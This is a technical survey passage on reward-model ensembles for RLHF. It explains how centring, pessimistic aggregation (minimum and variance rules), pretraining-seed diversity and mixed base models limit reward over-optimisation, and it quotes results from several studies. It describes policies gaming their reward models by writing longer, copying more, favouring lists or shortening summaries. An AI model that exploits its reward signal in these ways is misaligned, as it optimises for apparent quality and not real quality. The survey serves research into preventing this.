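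$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big) + \eta\,\big(r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l)\big)^2,$$

with $\eta = 0.01$. Take a pair with scores of 5.0 and 3.0, which add up to 8.0. Lowering both by 4.0 gives 1.0 and −1.0. The first term doesn't change, because the difference is still 2.0, and the second term falls to zero. Since nothing in the comparison loss resists such a shift, even a small $\eta$ is enough to fix the constant. All the members learn from the same pairs, so they all place zero midway between the two responses. On new prompts the alignment depends on how well each member generalises, so it is only approximate.

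The penalty is easy to leave out, because a single reward model works without it. *RewardUQ* (Yang, Stante and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of measuring a reward model's uncertainty and calls the centring step crucial but often overlooked. Without it, the standard deviation of the members' scores can be large even when the members agree about the answers, because their free constants differ. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models with identical data and settings, and the ten gave widely varying scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. Some of that variation may come from the free constants rather than from disagreement about the answer.

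Another common step is to standardise each member's scores by subtracting their average on a held-out set and dividing by their spread there. This corrects a member whose scores are too high or too widely spread overall, but it can't remove an offset that varies from prompt to prompt. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that these leftover offsets add their own term to the measured disagreement, so standardising can't replace centring when the aggregation rule uses the minimum or the variance.

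Coste and colleagues don't mention centring in their pipeline. When they trained on clean labels, the variance between members was small at the start of PPO, so the members' constants were probably similar. This is plausible when members share a pretrained model and training data, but it isn't guaranteed in general.

### Coste and colleagues' experiments

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' gold-reward design, using open models. The policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences gave the gold reward. They first fine-tuned the policy and the reward models on 10,000 demonstrations. The policy then generated two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the better one. In half of the experiments, they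 flipped 25% of these labels at random to imitate the rate at which human labellers disagree. The trained proxies agreed with the validation labels 60–75% of the time.

Most ensembles had five members. For best-of-n, Coste and colleagues drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a drift of 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter reward models and clean labels, all three rules reached gold scores up to about 30% higher than the average for a single member. With noisy labels, the gain was about 75%. The minimum and the variance rule showed no over-optimisation in either case, but the mean over-optimised with noisy labels.

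Win rates are easier to interpret than percentage gains, which depend on where a score's zero lies. The table shows how often the gold model scored responses higher when the variance rule at $\lambda = 0.5$, rather than a single reward model, was used for selecting responses or training the policy. All the comparisons used noisy labels.

| Size of each reward model | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
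| 7 million | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 44 million | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 73.8% | 63.1% |

The 75% gain in gold score thus corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons. The mean did worse under PPO. Its win rate was 50.8% with the smallest reward models, no better than a single model, and 56.2% with the largest.

In the PPO runs, the policy trained for 3,000 steps. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced over-optimisation but did not prevent it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimisation took a weight of 0.2, and the final gold score was much lower. As Gao and colleagues had found, the penalty acts much like early stopping, so a strong one also prevents real improvement. The penalty used with the ensemble was 20 times weaker, so the policy could move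 further while its quality was still rising.

With noisy labels, the mean gave its best final score at a penalty weight of 0.1, ten times the weight that suited the conservative rules. Coste and colleagues chose each method's weight by its final gold score, which a team using human preferences would not have. The conservative rules depend less on the choice of weight, since their final scores matched or beat the single-model average at every weight tested.

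The variance between members' scores during PPO suggests why the conservative rules helped. With noisy labels, the variance grew to about two and a half times its initial value when the policy trained on the mean, but rose only about 20% under the variance rule with $\lambda = 0.1$. With clean labels, it nearly tripled when the policy trained on the mean. Training on the mean therefore moved the policy towards responses that the members disagreed about, where a high average is most likely to depend on one member's mistake.

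With noisy labels and a KL weight of 0.01, Coste and colleagues continued PPO for much longer, to 10,000 steps, and the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best. When they raised the label noise to 35%, the ensembles still outperformed single models.

Choosing the best single member in advance would take less compute than running all five, but validation loss was a poor predictor of which would work best. Best-of-n selection using the member with the highest validation loss did not lead to over-optimisation, while selection using some members with lower losses did.

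#### The effect of size, data and settings

Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well in most cases, and both did noticeably better than three. A sharp threshold at four would be surprising, because averaging should bring smoothly diminishing returns. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the policy optimised for the mean of $k$ independently trained members approaches its limit at a rate of $1/\sqrt{k}$. The limit includes any bias the members share. At this rate, a fourth member reduces the distance from the limit by about 13% and a fifth by about 11%. Coste and colleagues used one PPO seed for these comparisons, so chance may explain part of the gap between three and four.

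Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the results, and ensembles improved them further at each model size. Five small reward models are an alternative to one large one only if a suitable large pretrained model is unavailable or too expensive; otherwise, a larger model size and an ensemble can be combined. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward models changed the policy more slowly, so Coste and colleagues doubled those PPO runs to 6,000 steps, and the benefit of the ensemble was clearer in the longer runs.

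The ensemble also remained useful with more data, at least up to 46,000 comparisons with 44-million-parameter reward models. An ensemble can therefore produce a better policy from the same labels, but Coste and colleagues do not estimate how many extra labels a single reward model would need to match it. Most values of $\lambda$ they tried worked about equally well, which is reassuring because the rule can be sensitive to $\lambda$ in close cases.

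#### Limits of the evidence

The largest reward model in these experiments had 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. All the prompts came from one set of instructions. The noise was also simpler than real labelling errors, because random flips lack the pattern created by a bias that many labellers share, such as a preference for long answers.

Coste and colleagues estimated KL under PPO as half the average squared log-ratio. This is a good approximation only while the two policies are close, so their PPO figures aren't directly comparable with KL values from other experiments.

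When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained by PPO on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub for a variety of airlines. The policies trained with the minimum and the variance rule didn't repeat themselves, but they placed the airport 43 and 70 miles away respectively, when it is about 14 miles from the city centre. Combining the ensemble's scores removed a pattern that the single reward model had wrongly rewarded, but it didn't give a small policy knowledge that it lacked.

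### Pessimism as a response to uncertainty

Coste and colleagues chose their three rules because each seemed reasonable. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from a single formula. They treat a response's reward as uncertain, with a probability distribution $p$ over its possible values. A five-member ensemble gives a crude approximation of $p$, in which each member's score has probability one fifth.

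The derivation then imagines an adversary that may replace $p$ with another distribution $Q$ to make the expected reward as low as possible. The adversary pays a cost of $\tau$ for each nat of KL divergence between $Q$ and $p$, so it can't simply assume the worst about everything. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total it can reach:

$$r_{\text{pess}} = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \tau\, \text{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) \Big\} = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big].$$

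To see why the two sides are equal, let $Z = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\tau}]$ and consider the distribution $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\tau}/Z$, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Rewriting $p$ in terms of $Q^*$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \tau\, \text{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) = \tau\, \text{KL}(Q \,\|\, Q^*) - \tau \log Z.$$

The KL divergence on the right is never negative and is zero when $Q = Q^*$, so the lowest possible total is $-\tau \log Z$.

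If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula becomes simpler. Averaging $e^{-r/\tau}$ means integrating an exponential whose exponent is, after completing the square,

$$-\frac{r}{\tau} - \frac{(r-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} = -\frac{(r - \mu + \sigma^2/\tau)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{\mu}{\tau} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau^2}.$$

The first term on the right is an ordinary normal curve with its centre moved, so it integrates to the same total as before. The average is thus $e^{-\mu/\tau + \sigma^2/(2\tau^2)}$, and taking the logarithm and multiplying by $-\tau$ gives

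$$r_{\text{pess}} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau}.$$

This is the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\tau)$. The adversary moves the centre of the curve down by $\sigma^2/\tau$, but the KL penalty adds back half of that. The other two rules are the extremes of $\tau$. As $\tau$ grows, the penalty for changing $p$ increases and the result approaches the mean. As $\tau$ shrinks towards zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest member's score, which gives the minimum.

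#### Where the variance rule goes wrong

Five scores rarely look normally distributed, and response B's don't. The table compares the exact formula with the variance rule for B, whose lowest score is 1.4.

| $\tau$ | Matching $\lambda$ | Exact pessimistic reward | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.71 | 1.22 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 1.47 | −17.44 |

The two agree when the penalty is small. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the variance rule already gives B a lower reward than any member did, and at $\lambda = 10$ the reward is absurdly low. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the members' scores could justify a reward below the lowest score.

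The variance also treats high and low outliers alike. A response C with scores of −0.6, 2.9, 2.8, 3.0 and 2.9 has the same mean and variance as B, so the variance rule gives both 1.22 at $\lambda = 0.5$. The exact formula gives B 1.71 and C only 0.90, because one member rates C very low. If the main concern is a single member that overrates a response, B is more suspicious than C, yet the exact formula penalises it less. The median ranks C higher, at 2.9 against 1.5 for B.

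Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because a few scores are not enough to estimate the full shape of the distribution. Even the variance is hard to estimate. With five members and normally distributed scores, the standard error of the estimate is about 71% of the true variance.

They also suggest setting $\tau$ equal to the weight of the KL penalty, which would leave nothing to tune. This looks far too pessimistic at the KL weights people use with PPO. A weight of 0.05 would mean $\lambda = 10$, and the 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used would mean $\lambda = 50$, whereas they got their results with values of $\lambda$ such as 0.1 and 0.5. Hahami and colleagues note that the two settings have different purposes and need not be equal. They offer no experiments, so a team would still have to choose $\lambda$ by testing.

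Whether uncertainty should lower the reward depends on the theory's assumptions. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version, which averages the ideal policy's weights $e^{r/\beta}$ over the possible rewards. For normally distributed scores, it gives $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which adds a bonus for uncertainty. The penalty comes from assuming an adversary, which is reasonable for PPO because it moves the policy towards overrated responses, but less suitable when the aim is to explore, as in active learning.

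### When pessimism costs performance

A conservative rule for combining scores helps when disagreement among ensemble members is a sign that a response is overrated. But members can also disagree because some underrate a good response, and the rule then steers the policy away from a real improvement.

Suppose the members' errors are independent, normally distributed and have the same variance for every response. Disagreement between members then doesn't indicate which responses are overrated. With five members, the mean's error has a standard deviation 0.45 times that of a single model, compared with 0.54 for the median and 0.67 for the minimum. The minimum is also lower on average, but by the same amount for every response, so this doesn't affect the ranking. In this case, using the minimum loses much of the noise reduction that averaging five members provides.

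Results from Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that real ensembles are sometimes close to this case. They trained fine-tune ensembles of five on human preferences, used PPO to train a summarisation policy at several KL weights, and scored its outputs with a much larger reward model. The table shows the scores.

| Size of each reward model | KL weight | Single model | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation |
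|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.38 | −0.36 |
| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −1.94 | −1.19 |
| 3 billion | 0.1 | 0.79 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.21 | 2.17 |

With the small reward models, weakening the penalty made the summaries worse under every rule, so the ensembles did not prevent over-optimisation. The summaries worsened least under the conservative rule. With the large reward models, weakening the penalty improved the summaries, and the mean worked best. At a weight of 0.1, subtracting the standard deviation removed almost all of the ensemble's advantage over a single model.

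Part of that loss may arise because a conservative rule can shrink the score differences between responses, so that the same KL weight holds the policy closer to its starting point. A fairer test would compare the rules when their policies have moved equally far from that point. The scoring model was also trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles, so it may have missed some of their errors.

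Results were similar with best-of-n, where a weaker signal can't reduce the drift. On a dataset of requests for help, with 3-billion-parameter models and 32 samples, the mean scored 0.884, the minimum 0.814 and a single model 0.811. On summaries, however, the minimum scored slightly higher than the mean with the smallest reward models.

These results are more consistent with those of Coste and colleagues than they first appear. In both sets of experiments, conservative rules helped most when the reward models were weak relative to the amount of optimisation, whether because they were small, were trained on noisy labels or faced PPO with little KL penalty. Stronger reward models make fewer large errors, so conservative rules help less and sacrifice more real improvement. A team with good reward models might therefore start with the mean and switch to a conservative rule if the members' disagreement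 grows quickly during PPO.

Pessimism can also be worthwhile for a team that cares more about avoiding a bad run than about getting the best average result. Banerjee and colleagues multiply the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its scores, so that the penalty for moving towards a response is larger when the ensemble members disagree about it. In a small simulation with three possible responses, ordinary training on noisy rewards left the policy worse than its starting point 39% of the time, against 0.15% with the variance-based penalty. They also trained 80 GPT-2 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with their version, using the mean and variance of ten reward models. The final rewards varied less between runs with the new penalty, but they acknowledge that ordinary training may achieve higher rewards when the reward estimates are accurate.

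None of these rules can penalise an error that every member makes to the same degree, because the error causes no disagreement between them. Afrin and Shihab prove that the members' scores alone can't distinguish such an error from real quality. How much an ensemble can protect PPO therefore depends on how much its members' errors differ.

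## Making ensemble members err differently

Averaging several reward models removes only the errors that they do not share. Suppose each of $k$ members scores a response with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error is the sum of $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, divided by $k^2$:

$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

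Averaging five members with independent errors leaves 20% of a single model's error variance. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, it leaves 44%, and at 0.8 it leaves 84%. Adding members reduces only the uncorrelated part of the error, so at 0.8 even a thousand members would leave slightly more than 80%. Two members with a correlation of 0.3 leave 65%, less than any number of members at 0.8.

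The same formula gives an effective number of members, $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$, which is the number of independent models that would reduce the variance by the same amount. Five members are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones at a correlation of 0.3, and to 1.2 at a correlation of 0.8.

### Changing the pretraining seed

Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensemble members were too alike because all came from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five versions at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text used for pretraining. They then fine-tuned each version with five more seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. A pretrain ensemble combines one reward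 model from each of the five pretrained versions.

Two of the three tasks used human comparisons, one of Reddit summaries and the other of an assistant's replies to requests for help. In the third, the policy summarised news articles, and the reward depended on whether the article supported the summary. The reward model for this task was trained on pairs of texts labelled by whether one follows from the other, so it needed no preference data.

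On familiar data, accuracy varied little with the seed, with a standard deviation across the 25 reward models of at most 1.2 points for every size and task. The models behaved differently when the team used them to select or train on new responses. This is called underspecification: many different models are equally accurate on data similar to the training data, but the training data don't determine how they behave elsewhere.

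Best-of-64 selection on the summaries shows the effect. At 3 billion parameters, a randomly chosen summary scored 0.67 on average. A reward model's top-ranked summary scored 2.88 under that model but only 2.35 under models with different pretraining seeds, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement disappeared. Two models with different pretraining seeds chose the same best summary only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two with the same seed. The gap between a model's own score and the score from models with other pretraining seeds was wider at 3 billion parameters than at 220 million, so larger models did not fix the problem.

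The reward models agreed less as PPO training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty. The team measured this by sampling five summaries per prompt at regular intervals during training and checking how similarly the reward models ranked them. Agreement was lowest between reward models with different pretraining seeds.

### Whether the extra diversity improves the policy

The next table shows how often the summary chosen by best-of-64 beat one from the supervised model. The ensembles averaged their members' scores, and the judge was the largest T5 model, fine-tuned on the same human comparisons.

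| Size of each reward model | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

At every size, pretrain ensembles, whose members have different pretraining seeds, gained at least twice as much over a single model as fine-tune ensembles did. The difference between the two ensembles was smaller on requests for help. There, with the largest reward models, best-of-32 won 77.9% of comparisons when a single model chose the response, 80.5% when a fine-tune ensemble did and 81.6% when a pretrain ensemble did.

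Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, which could instead be used for a larger reward model. A pretrain ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models did about as well on summaries as one 3-billion-parameter model. The five models have more parameters in total, so the ensemble would save no pretraining compute if each member were pretrained on as much text as the larger model.

PPO is a harder test. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for 20,000 steps at each KL weight and scored each policy with the same large T5 judge. The table shows the average scores for ensembles that used the mean of their members' rewards.

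| Task and reward-model size | KL weight | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help, 220 million | 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Help, 220 million | 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| Help, 770 million | 0.05 | 1.83 | 2.09 | 2.10 |
| Help, 770 million | 0.025 | 1.51 | 2.20 | 2.29 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |

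With 770-million-parameter reward models, lowering the KL weight made the single-model policy worse on both tasks but improved the pretrain-ensemble policy on both. With the smallest reward models, every policy got worse, though the pretrain-ensemble policy lost 0.53 points, compared with 1.46 for the fine-tune-ensemble policy. This is direct evidence that diversity among reward models can delay over-optimisation under PPO but doesn't always prevent it.

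The advantage is less consistent with large reward models. At 3 billion parameters and a KL weight of 0.01, the two kinds of ensemble scored almost the same on summaries when they used the mean (2.37 and 2.36), but the pretrain ensemble was clearly ahead with the median (2.43 against 2.21). On the news summaries, ensembles of either kind helped only a little. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the same simple strategy, writing very little, can earn high scores from every reward model for factual support.

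Adding pessimism to a more diverse ensemble also did not always help. In the weakly penalised help runs with 220-million-parameter reward models, subtracting the standard deviation raised the fine-tune ensemble's score from 0.04 to 0.24 but cut the pretrain ensemble's from 1.22 to 0.64. Members that differ more may also disagree more about good responses, so penalising disagreement would do more harm. The scores have no error bars, so the runs need repeating to confirm the pattern.

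### Why the two evaluators disagreed

The large T5 judge had been trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a second judge, PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on them. They showed it each pair of responses in both orders, sampled eight verdicts per order and took the majority. Because this required a lot of computation, they used PaLM 2 only for the 3-billion-parameter reward models.

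Ensembles also beat single models in PaLM 2's evaluations. With best-of-n, the pretrain ensemble did better than the fine-tune ensemble on summaries, but the two did not differ significantly on requests for help. Under PPO, the PaLM 2 evaluations showed more over-optimisation than the T5 scores did, with win rates falling as the policies moved further from the reference policy. The T5 scores in the PPO table are therefore probably too high for all the policies that drifted far.

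An earlier Anthropic experiment may have had a similar weakness. The researchers split their preference data in two, trained a reward model on each part, and used one for reinforcement learning and the other to evaluate the policy. The two scores diverged as the policy drifted, but both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data, so Eisenstein and colleagues argue that the gap may understate over-optimisation.

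### Errors that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked at how the policies' writing changed during PPO, using pretrain ensembles of 770-million-parameter models and the mean. They found five changes that the ensemble did not prevent:

- On requests for help, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50%, from about 8% in the preference data.
- The Reddit summaries doubled in length.
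- The Reddit summaries copied more from the post, and the longest passage shared with it also doubled.
- The news summaries became much shorter.
- The news summaries contained fewer numbers, a sign that they had become less specific.

The preference data only partly explain this. Preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more, and PPO exaggerated both tendencies far beyond anything in the data. But lists were equally common in preferred and rejected answers, so the reward models must have learned the preference for lists less directly, perhaps from another quality that lists tend to have.

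The ensemble members did not all reward lists equally. Policies trained on three of the five individual reward models reached roughly the same 50%, which suggests that the other two rewarded lists less. Combining their scores more conservatively than by taking the mean might have slowed the shift towards lists, but the mean was the only combination method for which the team reported these features.

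Disagreement between members is a poor warning of such errors because it is most informative near the training data, where small differences between members can change which response scores higher. Far from the data, the members may all extend the same trend. Suppose five reward models, trained on short summaries, learn to add 0.040, 0.045, 0.050, 0.055 and 0.060 points per extra word. A summary 100 words longer then gains 5.0 points under the mean and 4.0 under the minimum. The standard deviation grows by only 0.7, so subtracting it from the mean still leaves a gain of 4.3. Even the variance rule with $\lambda = 0.5$ would keep rewarding extra words until the summary was 1,000 words longer.

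Eisenstein and colleagues expect other methods of estimating uncertainty to have the same weakness if they ignore how far a response is from the training data. They suggest methods that measure this distance explicitly.

### Why synthetic labels gave a more favourable result

Coste and colleagues found that conservative rules with a small KL penalty prevented over-optimisation, even though they used only fine-tune ensembles, the less diverse kind. Several design differences could explain their better result.

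The source of the labels probably matters most to whether ensemble members err differently. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, a single gold model both labelled the training data and evaluated the policies. If it gave higher scores to lists or long answers, the reward models would learn to do the same, and the evaluation would count this as real quality. The remaining errors came largely from limited data, limited model size and random label flips, which affect each member differently, so averaging can reduce them. Human comparisons also contain preferences that many labellers share, and the ensemble members can all learn the same cruder versions of these.

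The training responses also came from different sources. Coste and colleagues trained their reward models on text from the same supervised model that PPO then started from. Eisenstein and colleagues' helpfulness comparisons used responses from a 52-billion-parameter model that was not the policy, so their reward models faced unfamiliar text from the start of PPO.

Training length is a less likely explanation, because Coste and colleagues' longest runs also stayed close to their best scores. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time. Researchers could test how much depends on the labels by relabelling Eisenstein and colleagues' comparisons with a gold model and keeping everything else fixed.

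### What disagreement can reveal about error

Afrin and Shihab worked out in August 2026 how shared errors limit an ensemble when someone searches for high-scoring responses. They write member $i$'s score for a response as

$$r_i = q + b_i + e_i,$$

where $q$ is true quality, $b_i$ is an offset that stays fixed for a given prompt, and $e_i$ is an error that varies between responses and averages zero. This assumes that the scores are already on a common scale. If the members also have the same offset, equal error variances and average correlation $\rho$, the expected variance between their scores is

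$$\mathbb{E}[s^2] = \sigma^2\,\frac{k-1}{k}\,(1-\rho).$$

Adding this to the variance of the average error gives exactly $\sigma^2$, so each member's error variance splits into a part that remains after averaging and a part that appears as disagreement. With five members and $\sigma^2 = 1$, a correlation of 0.3 gives a remaining variance of 0.44 and a disagreement of 0.56. At a correlation of 0.8, the figures are 0.84 and 0.16. For a given size of individual error, an ensemble therefore looks most certain when averaging reduces its error least.

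The scores alone don't determine the error that all members share, because adding any amount $h$ to a response's quality and subtracting $h$ from every member's error leaves every score unchanged. Separating quality from shared error requires outside evidence about quality or further assumptions about the errors.

#### A bound on the damage from search

The main guarantee concerns best-of-n. Let $z$ be the ensemble's average error on a response, and assume that $\mathbb{E}[e^{tz}] \le e^{t^2v/2}$ for every $t$. Errors with this property are called sub-Gaussian, because their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. For $n$ responses and any positive $t$,

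$$t\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_j z_j\Big] \;\le\; \log \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tz_j}\big] \;\le\; \log n + \frac{t^2v}{2}.$$

Dividing by $t$ and choosing $t = \sqrt{2\log n / v}$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_j z_j\Big] \;\le\; \sqrt{2v\log n}.$$

The chosen response's error cannot exceed the largest of the $n$ errors, so this bound also limits how much the ensemble overrates that response, apart from the average offset, which does not affect the choice. The chosen response is worse than the best available one by at most twice the bound. A worse response can win only if its error exceeds the best response's error by at least the difference in quality, and two errors can differ by at most the largest minus the smallest.

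With $n = 32$ and $\sigma = 1$, the upper bound on overrating is 2.63 for a single model. An ensemble of five members with normally distributed errors lowers it to 2.41 when the errors have a correlation of 0.8, and to 1.75 when the correlation is 0.3. Lower correlation therefore reduces the bound by a predictable proportion, but the bound still rises with $n$ unless the ensemble's remaining error is zero.

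In practice, the guarantee does not cover PPO. Afrin and Shihab extend it to a search in which earlier scores influence later responses, provided that, given the search so far, the errors still average zero and have light tails. They acknowledge that training can break this condition by moving the policy towards responses that the whole ensemble overrates.

#### Measuring the shared error

To estimate $\rho$, researchers usually treat a stronger model's score as true quality and subtract it from each member's score. Any error in the stronger model then enters every difference and looks like an error the members share. In a simulation where the true surviving variance was 0.625, adding independent noise of variance 0.5 to the score used as true quality raised the estimate to 1.12.

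Afrin and Shihab propose using two reference scores, calculating the ensemble's error against each, and taking the covariance between the two results. The reference scores' own errors cancel if they are independent of each other and of the ensemble's errors. In the simulation, this method brought the estimate back to 0.62. Two related language models are unlikely to have independent errors, so Afrin and Shihab recommend pairing a judge with a different kind of reference, such as a program that checks answers. A reference model can also cause the opposite mistake if it shares the ensemble's errors, because subtracting its score hides them. This may have happened with Eisenstein and colleagues' T5 judge.

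#### Tests on simulated and real reward models

In simulations with 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and $n$, the averages never exceeded the bounds, though the bounds were often loose. Overrating reached at most 56% of its bound, and the loss in quality reached at most 12%. The simulated errors were normally distributed, so these tests check the mathematics but not whether real reward models meet the assumptions.

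With real models, an ensemble of four reward models (two built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral) had an effective size of only about 1.5. Compared with one DeBERTa model, the ensemble reduced overrating in best-of-32 from 1.19 to 0.80 with one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 with another. The loss in quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The quality scores came from a single Llama-based reward model, whose own errors may have made the four look more alike than they are. The test also did not separate the benefit of adding more models from the benefit of adding these particular ones.

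A more careful test used school mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. Afrin and Shihab compared every subset of five reward models on the same responses. With 32 responses per problem, averaging all five models' scores selected a correct answer on 10% of the 120 test problems. That was 2.8 percentage points more than the average single model, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8. None of the alternatives, including taking the minimum score and choosing weights to reduce the surviving variance, reliably selected more correct answers than the plain mean. Only 3% of the policy's answers were correct, so larger differences could appear with a better policy.

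The team also tried to derive a usable safety limit from the theory without assuming normally distributed errors. With 80 pairs of responses for calibration, the limit was never tighter than the range of the scores, which is known without any data. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

### Mixing base models

T5 versions with different seeds still share an architecture and a source of text. Reward models built on different companies' language models should differ more, and a team can use published models instead of pretraining its own. In earlier work, Christian and colleagues found that the choice of base model explained 27% of the variance in how differently ten leading reward models ranked single-word answers. Using 977 prompts and responses from eight language models, *RewardBench 2* (2025) also reports that reward models slightly favour text from their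 own base model, and that the training data do not explain this. The policy and reward model often share a base model, so ensemble members built on other base models might correct some of that favouritism.

Training on the same comparisons can remove much of this diversity. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) changed the opening words of prompts and measured how preferences shifted. Each base model had its own consistent pattern before reward-model training, but afterwards the patterns were similar across all of them.

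In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found such shared errors in four reward models trained on the same Skywork dataset, two built on Gemma and two on Llama. They rewrote answers to add one feature at a time, such as jargon, and compared which version people and the reward models preferred. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs about jargon and vagueness. The models also strongly preferred lists, but so did people, and they disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. The training data offer a partial explanation for the errors on jargon, because when only one of two responses used jargon, the labels favoured it 54.4% of the time.

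Christian and colleagues found lasting differences between Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models on that same dataset. The two results are compatible if a reward model's scores depend on the comparisons where those contain a consistent signal, and on the base model where they don't. Mixing base models would then reduce errors where the labels have no consistent signal, but not errors that come from the labels.

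More capable base models may also become less diverse. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. (Mistakes in the answer key could contribute to this, since accurate models would then agree on an answer that the key marks as wrong.)

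Prompted judges from different model families can still make many of the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, with the majority of 100 human answers as the correct label. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the simulated panel. People often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But the judges were also equivalent to only about 2.0 independent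 judges on RewardBench, where they chose between pairs of responses.

The closest test under reinforcement learning is also discouraging. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average log-probability that four models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, assigned to "Yes" when evaluating a solution to a mathematics problem. This average is fairly conservative, because one very low probability pulls it down sharply. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. The evaluators had not been trained on preferences, and one of them was the policy itself, so a mixed ensemble of ordinary reward models might do better under PPO.

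### Varying the data or the objective

Training members on different data can also make their errors differ, but giving each member only a random half of the comparisons, as Gleave and Irving did, makes every member less accurate. The variance formula shows how far the correlation between members' errors must fall to make up for this. Suppose five members trained on all the data each have an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, so that their average has an error variance of 0.68. If halving the data raises each member's variance to 1.2, the correlation must fall below about 0.46 for the ensemble to improve. Neither Gleave and Irving's random halves nor Askell and colleagues' varied preference pretraining helped much.

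Training each ensemble member on data from a different group of labellers might help more than training on random halves of one dataset, because both halves keep any bias the labellers share. The team would then have to decide whether a disagreement between members reflects an error or a real difference in what people want.

Training members on different objectives could help more, because their errors can go in opposite directions. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, reward models for overall summary quality made summaries too long, while those for factual support made them too short. Averaging two members whose errors have equal variance and a correlation of −0.5 leaves 25% of a single model's error variance, close to the 20% left by five independent members. However, the two kinds of reward model came from separate tasks, and they were not combined in the experiments. Combining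 them would also require choosing a weight for each objective, and their errors might not cancel on features other than length.

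## Getting the benefit of an ensemble at lower cost

The most varied ensembles also need the most memory and compute, because each member is a separate network that must score every response. Five reward models with 7 billion parameters each take up about 70 GB at 16 bits per parameter. That nearly fills an 80 GB GPU before PPO has loaded the policy, the value function or the reference policy.

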